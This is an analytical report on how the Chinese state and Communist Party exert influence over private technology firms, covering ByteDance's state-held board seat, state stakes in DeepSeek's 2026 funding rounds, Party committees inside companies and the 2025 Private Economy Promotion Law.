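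Press reports cited by Sayari say the state bought into ByteDance because the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, and Beijing wanted to secure the app's algorithm. The dispute may explain the timing but not the choice of instrument, which regulators had planned five years earlier. ByteDance also said that the subsidiary the state bought into had no ownership of its global business or any say in it. Investors and lawyers told The Information in 2021 that the purchase was part of a wider effort to oversee news and social media, and that Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou would probably be next. All three had sold a stake by the end of 2023.

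### Appointing an editor-in-chief

At Chinese internet companies, the editor-in-chief is the chief censor. Suppose Douyin's managers want to replace a strict editor-in-chief with one who tolerates more celebrity gossip.

Without a state director, the managers can appoint a new editor and see whether anyone objects. The Cyberspace Administration of China may learn of it only through gossip. Officials can then summon the managers and, if that fails, suspend the app, as they did with Toutiao in 2018. By then the new editor has been at work for weeks or months, and a suspension also hurts advertisers and shareholders.

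Wu Shugang, a former head of the CAC division that supervised online commentary, became Beijing ByteDance's state director in 2021. The two other directors can outvote him on some matters, but the company's bylaws, which the Financial Times saw, require the state director's approval to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief. If managers wanted to replace a strict editor, Wu could block the change even if both other directors supported it. Nobody outside the company would need to know, and its share value would not change.

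The managers still choose whom to propose, so Wu can reject candidates but not pick them. They would probably ask Wu informally before proposing anyone. The rule on dismissals may matter more than the rule on appointments, because it protects an editor who annoys the managers by deleting popular videos. Wu can also chair the content safety committee or pick its chair, and can call a board meeting at any time.

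It is unknown whether Wu has ever refused a candidate. The veto also added less Party control at ByteDance than it would have at a company with no Party presence. The editor-in-chief, Zhang Fuping, was already secretary of ByteDance's Party committee, according to Sayari's records.

### What 1% adds to the power to fine

The state could already fine ByteDance or close its apps, but the platform crackdown showed that such punishments can do damage well beyond their target. A state-appointed director can instead block individual decisions at a single company, and can do so repeatedly.

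Beyond content, the seat gives Wu a say over the subsidiary's strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on its top three executives and their pay.

But a state director on a subsidiary's board sees only the matters that come before that board. Didi's parent company made the decision to list in New York, and a state director at its Chinese licence holder might have had no vote on it. Golden shares therefore work well for controlling content, which the domestic company publishes, but poorly for controlling what a corporate group does abroad. They also depend on the state's older powers. ByteDance sold 1% of its main Chinese unit for 2 million yuan to a group that included a fund connected to its own regulator, and it seems very unlikely that it would have given any other investor those terms.

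Some companies' actions support the view that a state stake also protects them. Under the 2016 plan for news portals, a company would have received a licence in return for its shares, and Toutiao got into trouble the next year for carrying news without a permit. An official who approved the editor-in-chief also shares some responsibility for what the editor lets through. Tencent pushed for a state buyer from its home city, Shenzhen, and executives at the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai, rather than trying to keep the state out altogether. They may have expected a local body to be friendlier than the CAC, since local governments depend on large employers.

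Tencent did not get the buyer it wanted for the 1% stake in Shenzhen Yayue, which went to Wangtou Zhicheng, a vehicle of the CAC-linked fund. The vehicle had existed since July 2022, so the fund may have been preparing to invest while Tencent was still bargaining.

Little evidence shows how much protection a stake provides. In September 2026, the CAC reportedly summoned Alibaba over the leaked chatbot queries, more than three years after the CAC's fund bought into Guangzhou Lujiao, though the regulator soon focused on other companies. A stake can also be a liability abroad. In 2022, ByteDance removed its name from the subsidiary's title, partly to distance its global products from Wu, two people told the Financial Times.

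### The national AI fund and DeepSeek

The state has also invested in technology companies at market prices. In early 2025 it launched the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan (about US$8.2 billion). The money came from the third phase of the "Big Fund", which the government created to build up the chip industry. The AI fund invests widely, and in November 2026 Sina reported that the fund had bought a stake in a much smaller company, Shenzhen's Shiyuan Technology.

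The AI fund's best-known investment is in DeepSeek, which had taken no outside money before 2026. When the company began raising money that spring, people expected the Big Fund to lead the round, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Instead, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led it with about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the AI fund only 1 billion.

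Under the round's unusual terms, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and keep their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Only the AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, received voting rights and could sell at any time, according to a report by The Information summarised in 陈's *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (2026). The other investors were not expected to get board seats, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI fund got one.

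The deal closed in June. In July the company register showed the AI fund with 0.28%, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

A second round followed within months. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan, then doubled the target and raised about 105.5 billion at a valuation of about 615.5 billion (US$91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). State-owned investors supplied about 27% of this money, compared with 2% in the first round, according to figures from The Information summarised by Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet. These investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two large brokerages. The AI fund added another 1 billion yuan. The 2% figure for the first round may be slightly too low, because several state banks had an indirect interest in it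 through a separate national fund for green development.

### Who holds the votes in DeepSeek

DeepSeek registered its new shareholders on 17 November 2026. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) listed the holdings:

| Shareholder | Stake | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang, to judge by his total holding |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
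| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership | 17.27% | Second-round investors; Liang controls the managing partner |
| Hangzhou Chengli partnership | 7.04% | First-round investors; Liang manages their money |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state |

*DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) estimates that Liang owns about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. He also controls how the outside investors' shares vote, because he owns 99% of the company that manages Hangzhou Chengyan.

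State investors' financial interest in DeepSeek is much larger than their voting power. They contributed about 28.5 billion of the second round's 105.5 billion yuan (27%), which bought roughly 4.6% of the company at the new valuation. The AI fund's first investment brings the total to a little under 5%. China Mobile contributed 7.65% of the Chengyan money, which gives it an interest of about 1.3% in DeepSeek. That is more than three times the AI fund's stake, but unlike the AI fund, China Mobile has no direct vote.

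If each share carries one vote, even the AI fund's 0.39% of DeepSeek is too small to block anything. ByteDance's state director has power because of the company's bylaws, not the state's 1% stake, so the important question is whether DeepSeek agreed to similar clauses. No such clause has become public. The prices suggest a different kind of deal, since the AI fund paid 2 billion yuan for its stake, whereas ByteDance's state investors paid 2 million yuan for 1% of a subsidiary.

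DeepSeek also seems to have had a strong bargaining position. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room for negotiation. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. DeepSeek vetted investors and turned down one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. In the first round, Liang's team demanded the identities of everyone behind each fund, reportedly to keep shares from going to unknown owners. Such checks would help DeepSeek avoid the suspicions about hidden shareholders that may have damaged Ant. Boyu Capital, whose stake in Ant reportedly worried officials in 2020, was an openly named investor in DeepSeek's second round.

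The CAC was reportedly investigating DeepSeek in September 2026, two months after the state AI fund appeared on the company's register. The fund and the CAC are separate bodies with different aims, so investment by one does not guarantee leniency from the other.

### Platform state capitalism

Angela Zhang and S. Alex Yang of London Business School explain these investments more broadly as part of what they call "platform state capitalism". They compare the Chinese government to the owner of a digital platform, such as an app store. The government attracts companies with subsidies and other incentives, writes the rules for how they deal with one another, and then makes it hard for them to leave.

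Zhang applied the idea to DeepSeek in The Wire China, shortly before the first round closed, and contrasted it with reported American talks about government stakes in AI companies. On a platform, some products make others more valuable, as a popular game does for a console. DeepSeek's models could do this for Chinese chips. If the models run well on Huawei's Ascend processors, developers who want to use them have a reason to buy those processors, and more software will then support the chips. The state's return would then include extra demand for Chinese hardware as well as any profit on its shares.

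Zhang points out that private platforms invest in the same way. Alibaba has reportedly put money into Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, three other leading AI developers, and paid for some of its stakes partly in credits for its cloud service. The start-ups then have to train their models on Alibaba's computers. Critics of state investment cite the waste and corruption in China's earlier chip funds. Zhang answers that these critics judge each investment separately and overlook what it does for the rest of the system.

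The second-round investors fit this account fairly well. They include two telecommunications operators, the chipmaker SMIC, the memory-chip maker CXMT and manufacturers of phones, cars and household appliances, many of which could supply DeepSeek or use its models. According to 杨, most of the industrial investors cared more about working with DeepSeek than about the return on their shares.

But DeepSeek chose these investors and set their terms, whereas in Zhang and Yang's model the state organises the system. The timing also weakens the idea that state equity steers product development. DeepSeek worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Ascend chips before the AI fund became a shareholder, so something else had pushed it towards Chinese hardware, perhaps the difficulty of buying American chips. Zhang and Yang's theory describes state policy as a whole, including subsidies, rules and exit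 controls, better than it explains what a 0.39% stake can do.

State holdings in Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu are harder to establish than those in DeepSeek. Alibaba's investments do not rule out state ones, and Zhipu and MiniMax are both listed, so anyone can buy their shares. But gaining control of such companies at market prices would be very expensive. Zhipu was worth about US$95 billion in June 2026, more than ten times the AI fund's starting capital of 60 billion yuan, all of which would have bought less than a tenth of DeepSeek in November. A golden share would cost almost nothing by comparison. Sayari warned in 2024 that officials could extend the system beyond media companies, and a chatbot that answers questions about the news is close to what the 2017 order already covers.

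## Party committees inside private firms

The Party can have an organisation inside a company without owning shares in it. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law obliges firms to provide the "necessary conditions" for its activities. By 2017 about 73% of private firms had a Party organisation, up from 21% in 2010. But in a private firm this organisation has no legal power over business decisions, so its influence depends on who runs it and how much the firm wants to please officials.

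### How a committee forms and whom it answers to

According to Aifang Ma's *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (2024), a firm with fewer than 50 Party members forms a branch, one with 50 to 100 forms a general branch, and one with more than 100 forms a committee. People often call all three "committees" or "cells". The members elect a secretary, but a higher Party body can appoint one if it decides that conditions for an election "are not ready". The company pays the running costs.

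The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2021) described the three-member rule as compulsory and said it effectively gave the Party a say in company decisions. In practice, officials are more flexible. Aifang Ma found that local Party bodies seldom punish firms that have enough members but no suitable secretary, while some firms below the threshold come under pressure to join a shared branch. In Dezhou, Shandong province, six Party members from five small internet companies formed a shared branch in 2020.

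Party committees in internet firms report to a local "internet sector Party committee", whose leader also directs the local cyberspace administration. The official who receives a committee's reports may therefore also run the local office that regulates the company's content.

The party secretary is usually a senior manager. This was true at 76.7% of the 722 internet firms that officials classed as important, according to a 2021 report that Aifang Ma quotes. At NetEase, a large games and internet company, the secretary in 2023 was one of twelve vice presidents.

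Much of the committees' daily work is mundane, such as holding study sessions, recruiting members, organising charity and passing on employees' complaints. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) described a Party service centre in the Shanghai tower that houses StepFun, an AI start-up that has an employee responsible for Party affairs. When StepFun's employees complained about parking fees and the cost of meals, the centre negotiated discounts. It also offers yoga classes and keeps cats. Xinhua was promoting the system, so it had little reason to look for conflict.

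### Who decides in state and private firms

Suppose a state-owned company and a private one each want to buy a competitor. At the state-owned company, managers must take the plan to the Party committee before the board formally decides. The chairman is normally also the Party secretary, and the Party chooses the senior executives. If the committee objects, the board will probably never vote on the plan.

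A private company's board can approve a purchase without asking the company's Party committee. Party guidance from 2012 suggests inviting the committee's secretary to important meetings, where he or she can comment but has no veto. The founder can ignore the comments, though doing so may be uncomfortable if the company will soon need a licence.

Some private firms give their Party committees more weight than the law requires. CVTE, an electronics manufacturer in Guangzhou, had about 1,700 Party members among its 6,000 employees in 2023. Most of the seven committee members held management jobs that matched their Party roles: the head of risk control handled Party discipline, the personnel manager handled Party organisation, and the secretary was chief strategic resources officer. Neither the chief executive nor any director sat on the committee. The committee could influence a plan while managers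 were preparing it, but the board made the final decision.

### Coverage figures

The Party's organisations spread quickly after 2010:

| Year | Companies | Share with a Party organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Private companies | 1.5% |
| 2003 | Private companies | 6% |
| 2010 | Private companies | 21% |
| 2017 | Private companies | 73% |
| 2020 | The 500 largest private companies | 92% |

China had 5.25 million primary-level Party organisations at the end of 2024, the latest national total. This includes those in villages, schools and government offices, so it cannot be used to update the 73% figure.

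Aifang Ma checked the top 100 internet companies in a 2020 industry ranking for Party organisations. She found them in 76 of the 89 private companies, including all the private ones in the top 30. The other 13 may have had organisations they did not publicise.

These figures are weak evidence of influence. In 2012 the Party leadership made full coverage an official goal, which gave local officials a reason to set up organisations even if those organisations would do nothing. The scholars Yan and Huang found that many were inactive and that some owners used them for their own purposes. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a small biotechnology company based in Singapore, said the committee at its Guangzhou branch was mainly symbolic.

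### A study session at ByteDance

In April 2018, the month of Zhang Yiming's apology, ByteDance's Party committee met to discuss a recent speech by Xi Jinping on internet policy. Zhang Fuping, the Party secretary and editor-in-chief, led the meeting, which was open to Party members and people hoping to join. Zhang Yiming and other senior managers gave talks on topics such as "spreading positive energy", according to China Media Project's *Tech firms tilt toward the party* (2018).

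Zhang Fuping said that ByteDance was a technology company "with a media nature" and must put correct guidance of opinion first. Zhang Yiming had once rejected the media label for Toutiao. The change followed regulators' orders earlier that month and was not the committee's doing, but the committee gave the Party a place to explain the new line to the people who would have to apply it.

Zhang Fuping's two jobs also make it hard to tell how much power the committee itself had. As editor-in-chief he could have an article removed, and as Party secretary he could call a meeting about why such articles were harmful. If his other job had given him no control over content, the same committee would have mattered much less to Toutiao's readers.

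In a 2023 lawsuit, former ByteDance engineer Yintao Yu claimed that a Party unit known as the "Committee" guided how the company promoted Communist values, and that the Party could reach American users' data through a "backdoor" (Axios, *Ex-ByteDance exec claims CCP "maintained" access to U.S. data*, 2023). ByteDance called the claims baseless. In December 2024 a federal judge found that Yu had committed perjury and imposed sanctions that ended the case in that court (Clough, *ByteDance Ex-Coder Perjured Himself In Suit, Judge Finds*, 2024). Yu was still fighting the ruling in April 2026 (Eslinger, *Ex-ByteDance Exec Fights Perjury Sanction At 9th Circ*, 2026). ByteDance certainly had a Party committee, but Yu's claims are poor evidence that it had access to user data.

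### United front work with entrepreneurs

A committee organises employees who are already Party members. To reach founders and investors, many of whom are not members, the Party relies on "united front work", its long-running effort to win over influential people outside its ranks.

On 15 September 2020, less than six weeks before Jack Ma's speech in Shanghai, the General Office of the CCP Central Committee published its *Opinion on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*. It covers private companies' main investors, controlling owners and shareholding managers, as well as Hong Kong and Macao businesspeople who invest on the mainland. It calls private businesspeople "our people" and instructs officials to build a core group who are "reliable and useful at critical moments". China Daily reported that Xi also told business federations to help unite entrepreneurs around the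 Party.

The opinion combines supervision with favours. Officials are to keep a database of prominent businesspeople, educate them and their heirs, and recruit suitable ones into the Party. In return, they are to consult entrepreneurs on laws and economic plans, help companies collect unpaid debts, and correct cases in which the authorities wrongly took private property, which matters a lot because China's courts answer to the Party.

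The opinion also promises to "guide" private firms towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". In state firms, that phrase has meant giving the Party a formal role in management. But the opinion does not give private firms' committees a vote, and it sets no penalty for firms that keep their old structure.

A company's Party committee has its most concrete influence over political appointments. The rules require officials to seek the opinion of the Party organisation in a businessperson's company before selecting that person for a legislature or an advisory body. These bodies have little power to decide policy, but their members meet officials and can submit proposals. Early in 2020, Shenzhen's internet sector Party committee recommended 17 entrepreneurs for such seats, according to Aifang Ma. A founder who wants a seat therefore has a personal reason to stay on good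 terms with the company's committee, even though it cannot overrule him at work.

### Party clauses in company charters

Company charters are a better source than coverage figures for how much formal power firms give the Party, because a charter sets out how a company makes decisions and shareholders have to approve changes to it. In 2015 the leadership told state-owned firms to write the Party into their charters, and it later issued model clauses. It did not ask private firms to do the same.

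Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, searched the disclosures of 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen and checked the results by hand. Between 2015 and 2018, about 90% of the state-owned firms added Party clauses, compared with 5.9% of the private ones (143 of 2,438). The two groups also chose different clauses:

| Clause | State firms that added Party clauses | Private firms that added Party clauses |
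|---|---|---|
| The firm has a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults it before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult it before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The gap is even wider when the firms that added nothing are included. About two-thirds of all the state firms required their boards to consult the committee first, compared with about 2% of the private ones.

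Private firms were more likely to add clauses if a director or the chief executive had once held a fairly senior government or Party post. Such a connection raised the probability by nearly 3 percentage points, a large difference when the average was under 6%, but was only weakly related to how much power the clauses gave the Party. Lin and Milhaupt concluded that most of these private firms were signalling loyalty without giving the Party a say in their decisions.

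The sample excludes companies listed only abroad, including Alibaba and Tencent, and unlisted ones such as ByteDance. It also ends a year before the leadership called on private firms to strengthen their Party organisations. By 2022 nearly half of listed private firms had Party clauses. About 82% of those firms used standard wording that only repeats the Company Law, so the number of clauses grew much faster than the power they conferred. The clause also became a weaker sign of loyalty because so many firms had adopted it.

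### What committees change

Several statistical studies have found that private firms with Party organisations behave differently from those without. Yu and Chen linked Party organisations to more charitable giving, Dong and colleagues to better social insurance for employees, and Zheng and colleagues to better audits. Other researchers found similar links with innovation and company performance.

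It is hard to tell how much of this the committees cause. A company with 2,000 employees is likely to have at least three Party members, a personnel department and proper insurance, while a workshop with 20 employees may have none of these. Comparing the two would make committees appear to benefit workers even if they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for size and profit, but they cannot easily adjust for an owner's eagerness to please officials, which might lead the owner both to set up a committee and to make a large donation to charity.

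The links with insurance and charity are still plausible, because officials want both and a committee is a convenient way to ask for them. Managers seem to object more when the Party's requests affect who gets which job. Chen and Lin (2021) found that firms that wrote the Party into their charters generally accepted some interference in organisation or management but were less willing to accept direct control over personnel.

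### Monitoring, signalling or access

Aifang Ma thinks committees let officials monitor content moderation, editorial hiring and investment plans, and deal with problems early. The distribution of committees across firms supports her view. Even small internet firms were likely to have a committee if they dealt in content, while the 13 firms without a visible committee mostly sold services such as data hosting or recruitment. In 2015 Weibo set up its committee under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing and put Party members in content moderation jobs.

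Party secretaries' reports are not public, and secretaries who are also senior managers have to report on decisions they helped make. Alibaba had a Party organisation from 2000, yet it imposed exclusive contracts on merchants for five years before regulators acted. Either the committee did not report the practice or nobody acted on the report. Officials also seem to have doubted that committees were enough, since the state bought a share in ByteDance's main Chinese unit even though the company already had a Party secretary, Zhang Fuping.

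Signalling explains why firms adopted charter clauses better than it explains why they keep a Party committee active, because most private firms chose the least demanding clauses. Access to officials is probably a stronger reason to keep a committee active. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security software company 360, is not a Communist Party member, but his company has had a Party organisation since 2011 and he joined the national advisory body in 2018. In 2022 he proposed that cities build digital security services, which 360 sells. Firms that officials praise for their Party work also find it easier to get bank loans, according to Aifang Ma. But this access has limits. Ant's share sale did not go ahead, even though Alibaba had a Party organisation and Jack Ma was a Party member.

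For most private firms, there is stronger evidence that Party committees serve for signalling and access than for monitoring, but it comes mainly from ordinary times. The writer Richard McGregor described a private firm's Party organisation as a "sleeper cell" that the Party could activate in a crisis. In a mild example, NetEase's committee guided a team during the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022 that checked the company's news and advertising against the official line and made more than 200 suggestions, though the company's director of public affairs said the committee had no influence on commercial decisions.

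## The return of the entrepreneurs after 2022

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping shook hands with Jack Ma at a meeting of entrepreneurs in Beijing, a little over four years after the authorities halted Ant's share sale. Ten weeks later the legislature passed China's first law devoted to private business. Officials had been courting private companies since 2022 because they needed investment and jobs. But they kept the powers they had used in the platform crackdown. On the day of the meeting they were still detaining Bao Fan, a banker who had worked on some of the country's biggest technology listings.

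### Official promises in 2022 and 2023

Vice Premier Liu He promised in March 2022 that officials would soon finish "rectifying" the large platforms, and in January 2023 regulators signalled that the campaign was ending. In July 2023 the Party and the State Council jointly issued guidance on helping private firms grow. Under this guidance, officials were to record government bodies' broken contracts, unpaid bills and refusals to carry out court judgments in a national credit database, though not on the platform open to the public (Horsley 2025, *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*).

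The same guidance called for stronger Party leadership over private companies, according to WilmerHale's *China Issues New Policy to Boost Private Economy* (2023). The NDRC, the state planning agency, followed on 1 August with a list of short-term measures. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NDRC also promoted a system in which agencies assess how a new rule would affect the economy and business sentiment. The system addressed a problem investors had seen in 2021, when one agency after another announced damaging rules within weeks. But because officials assess other officials' plans, the system works only while the leadership wants restraint.

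### The meeting of 17 February 2025

Xi had held two similar meetings as leader, in 2018 and 2020. Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang attended the 2025 symposium, and Wang Huning of the Politburo Standing Committee presided, according to Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025). Wang and Ottinger's *Xi's Hard Tech Avengers* notes that the heads of the Party's propaganda and united front departments also attended.

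Chinese commentators drew up seating charts from the television footage. The table combines the official report, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, with the seating described in Lee's *Xi Jinping’s seating plans signal who has Beijing’s favor* (2025).

| Entrepreneur | Company | Place at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ren Zhengfei | Huawei (telecoms equipment, AI chips) | Directly opposite Xi; spoke |
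| Wang Chuanfu | BYD (electric cars) | Beside Ren; spoke |
| Liu Yonghao | New Hope (agriculture) | Beside Ren; spoke |
| Yu Renrong | Will Semiconductor (chips) | Prominent seat; spoke |
| Wang Xingxing | Unitree (robots) | Spoke |
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi (phones, electric cars) | Spoke |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek (AI) | Front row, prominent seat; did not speak |
| Jack Ma | Alibaba | Front row, further from the centre; did not speak |
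| Pony Ma | Tencent | Front row, further from the centre; did not speak |
| Robin Li | Baidu | Not seen at the meeting |
| Richard Liu | JD.com | Absent |

Lee concludes that the leadership had come to favour "hard tech" over internet platforms. The speakers' list supports this better than the seating does, because none of the six speakers runs an internet platform. At least four of them sat near the centre, but perhaps only because they were speaking. That would not explain Liang's prominent seat, since he did not speak. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also attended a closed-door meeting with Premier Li in January.

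Baidu's shares fell 7% in Hong Kong that Monday and JD.com's fell more than 3%, according to Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders*. Baidu lost US$2.4 billion of market value, nearly as much as Alibaba's record fine. No official had criticized Baidu, but investors evidently placed a high value on an invitation from Xi.

In his speech, Xi said the Party's basic policies on private business would not change. He promised action on unpaid government bills, excessive fines and arbitrary inspections. He also told entrepreneurs to bring their thinking into line with the Party's view of the economy, and said no company could escape responsibility for breaking the law.

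### How far Ma came back

Ma had begun to reappear around 2023, visiting Alibaba's campus and posting on its internal forum, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Xi voices support for Jack Ma, China private sector chiefs* (2025). The China analyst Bill Bishop took the front-row seat and the handshake as clear signs that Ma had been "rehabilitated". Da Silva's *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?* reported that others were less sure, because Ma did not speak and Chinese media gave his attendance little coverage. One Weibo user congratulated him on his "safe landing".

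The meeting restored Ma's respectability but not the majority voting control of Ant that he had given up in 2023. Alibaba recovered more, gaining over US$90 billion in market value between the start of 2025 and mid-February. Two of Ma's earliest colleagues, Joe Tsai and Eddie Wu, had committed the company to AI in 2024, and Apple had chosen its technology for iPhones sold in China. Most of the gain reflected excitement about AI and came before the meeting, though rumours of it had also lifted the shares.

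### Why the leadership changed its tone

The leadership brought entrepreneurs back into favor partly because the economy was weak. In 2022, growth fell to 3.1%, one of the lowest rates in decades. Property investment dropped by about 10%, and many young people could not find work. Protests against pandemic lockdowns late that year, partly over lost incomes, made recovery more urgent. By the official count, private companies provide about 80% of urban jobs, so the leadership could hardly reduce unemployment without them.

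Rivalry with the United States added to the pressure. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT appeared a month later and showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. In early 2025 President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on all Chinese goods. *Not just Alibaba’s Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) quotes the economist Larry Hu: "Beijing is turning more pro-business as the trade war 2.0 looms."

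DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that a private Chinese company could come close to the best American models. That success explains Liang's seat, but not the change of policy, which was already well under way. The government had published a draft of the private-business law for comment in October 2024, according to the legislative record in NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025). That was before both Trump's election and DeepSeek's breakthrough, though both events may have sped up the law and made the public courtship of entrepreneurs warmer.

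### Why such promises are hard to believe

A ruler who can punish at will has trouble convincing investors that he won't. Economists call this the credible-commitment problem. During a slump, the ruler wants investment and may mean his promise not to punish. Once the money is in factories and companies, the owners cannot easily take it out, and as the economy strengthens, the ruler has less to lose by punishing them. Investors foresee this and trust the promise less.

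Suppose an investor can put 100 million yuan into a new online business. It will be worth 130 million if officials leave it alone and 30 million if they crack down. If p is the chance of a crackdown:

expected value = 130 × (1 − p) + 30 × p = 130 − 100p

The investment has a positive expected return only if p is below 30%. An investor who estimates p at 40% expects to end up with 90 million and doesn't invest. If a promise from the ruler lowers that estimate to 20%, the expected value rises to 110 million and the investor goes ahead. But if the ruler can break the promise without consequence, the estimate may stay at 40%.

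Chinese investors had heard these promises before. In November 2018 Xi told entrepreneurs that they were "our own people" and that officials would protect their personal and property rights. In July 2020, at his second meeting with business leaders, he urged them to be confident, but the authorities halted Ant's share sale fifteen weeks later.

A government can make its promises more believable by building a reputation for restraint or by giving others the power to enforce them. Reputation helps only while the ruler cares about future investment. If the Carnegie Endowment is right that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong, investors face the most risk after the promises have succeeded in attracting investment. The 2025 law attempted to make the promises enforceable by others, so its value depends on who can enforce it.

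### What the 2025 law binds officials to do

The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect on 20 May 2025 and has 78 articles. Most of them restate older laws and policies. Horsley and The Diplomat's *China’s First Law to Promote Private Enterprise* (2025) single out these duties:

| Articles | What the law requires of officials |
|---|---|
| 12 | Give private firms equal access to state support |
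| 45 | Do not apply new rules to private firms retroactively |
| 60, 62, 64, 66 | Do not misuse jurisdiction, arrest people arbitrarily or raid firms in other regions for gain |
| 61 | Do not impose unlawful fees, fines or levies |
| 66–70, 72 | Pay firms on time, keep contracts when officials or plans change, and do not unlawfully seize or freeze assets |
| 71–73 | Accept personal punishment for violations |

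The Diplomat argues that without clear penalties or means of enforcement, the law may be mere rhetoric. That is slightly too harsh, because Articles 71–73 make individual officials liable. But those articles leave the punishment to other laws, and the state itself decides whether to impose it.

A wronged company can complain or sue, as it could before the law. Rui Meng, an economist at a Shanghai business school, told the South China Morning Post that the law would help entrepreneurs in cases against local governments, and hoped courts would accept more such cases. But companies seldom sue, because they want to stay on good terms with their regulators. Caixin's *China’s New Law for Private Business Needs Judicial Teeth* (2025) added that the law's standards were unclear and that nobody had experience of enforcing it.

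Legislators also left several stronger measures out of the law. The February 2025 draft would have required the State Council and local governments to report regularly to legislatures on how they were helping private business. The final version dropped this requirement, and the official report published with it did not mention the change. The law regulates how the state disciplines untrustworthy private companies through the credit system, but omits the matching 2023 plan for untrustworthy government bodies.

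The most important gap concerns changes in national policy. Officials must compensate a company if they break a specific commitment to it, but not if a general rule destroys its business, as the 2021 tutoring rules did to a whole industry. In more than 150 treaties, China has promised foreign investors compensation for such losses. In a 2023 survey cited by Brookings' *Will China's private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (2025), private companies named inconsistent policy as their greatest concern about the business environment.

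The law may therefore help protect companies from county governments that invent fines, because Beijing has its own reasons to stop that practice. It does not protect them from Beijing. Articles 2 and 5 place private business under Party leadership and require its operators to support that leadership, so the law would be unlikely to help a company that defied the Party.

### Bao Fan and the raids from other provinces

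Bao Fan founded the investment bank China Renaissance in 2005. He oversaw large share sales by technology companies and the 2015 merger between Didi and its main competitor, according to AFP's *Chinese tech financier released after probe* (2025). In February 2023, a month after regulators signalled the end of the platform crackdown, the bank announced that it could not reach him. It later said he was "cooperating" with an investigation, and in February 2024 it announced that he had stepped down as its head. Later that year, Fortune reported that he had lost $750 million in wealth (*One of China's most famous bankers loses $750 million in wealth*, 2024).

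The authorities released Bao Fan in August 2025 after about two and a half years, so they were holding him when they issued the 2023 guidance, when Xi met the entrepreneurs and when the new law took effect. They never publicly explained the detention, though reports linked it to an inquiry into a former colleague, according to The Nation Thailand's *Prominent Chinese financier Bao Fan freed after over two years in detention* (2025). He still owned nearly 49% of the bank.

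Bao's case was part of a sweep through the financial industry, so it is weak evidence of policy towards technology companies. It is relevant here because Bao's shareholders had no public charges to assess, whereas an open trial lets a founder contest the charges and investors judge how serious they are. Liu Yonghao, one of the six speakers in 2025, had publicly criticised detentions of businesspeople and still got a seat beside Ren, which suggests that such criticism does not always end in disgrace.

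Entrepreneurs faced a different danger from local governments, many of which lost their income from property when the market collapsed. Some sent police into richer provinces to arrest business owners on doubtful charges, such as tax evasion or links to organised crime, and seize their assets. The Diplomat cites a report that police from other provinces had arrested more than 10,000 entrepreneurs in Guangdong since 2023. It does not name the report or explain how the arrests were counted, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

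Chen reported in *China's new private sector law takes aim at 'profit-driven' enforcement* that legislators strengthened the clauses against these raids after the first draft. Wang Zhenjiang, a vice-minister of justice, promised a campaign against abusive enforcement and new regulations on supervising enforcement. But the law did nothing to improve local governments' finances, and indebted governments kept breaking contracts and withholding payments.

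Criminal law meanwhile reached further into private companies. An amendment had already extended three offences from state-company staff to private-company staff. Since 1 May 2026 a judicial interpretation has also given both groups the same penalties for corruption and bribery, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Private Firms Need Civil Remedies, Not Criminal Charges* (2026). Owners can use these offences against dishonest managers, but the offences also give police more grounds for entering a private company.

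### Investment and AI founders by late 2026

The early response from investors was poor. Private investment was already shrinking when legislators debated the law, and foreign direct investment had fallen 27.1% in 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50% lower than a year earlier, despite DeepSeek's success. But only six weeks of that quarter came after Xi's meeting, and American limits on investment in China also kept money away.

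By 2026 investors were competing for stakes in DeepSeek and were willing to give up their votes to get them. This shows confidence in one company whose founder had Xi's favour, and can't be used to predict how a less favoured start-up would fare.

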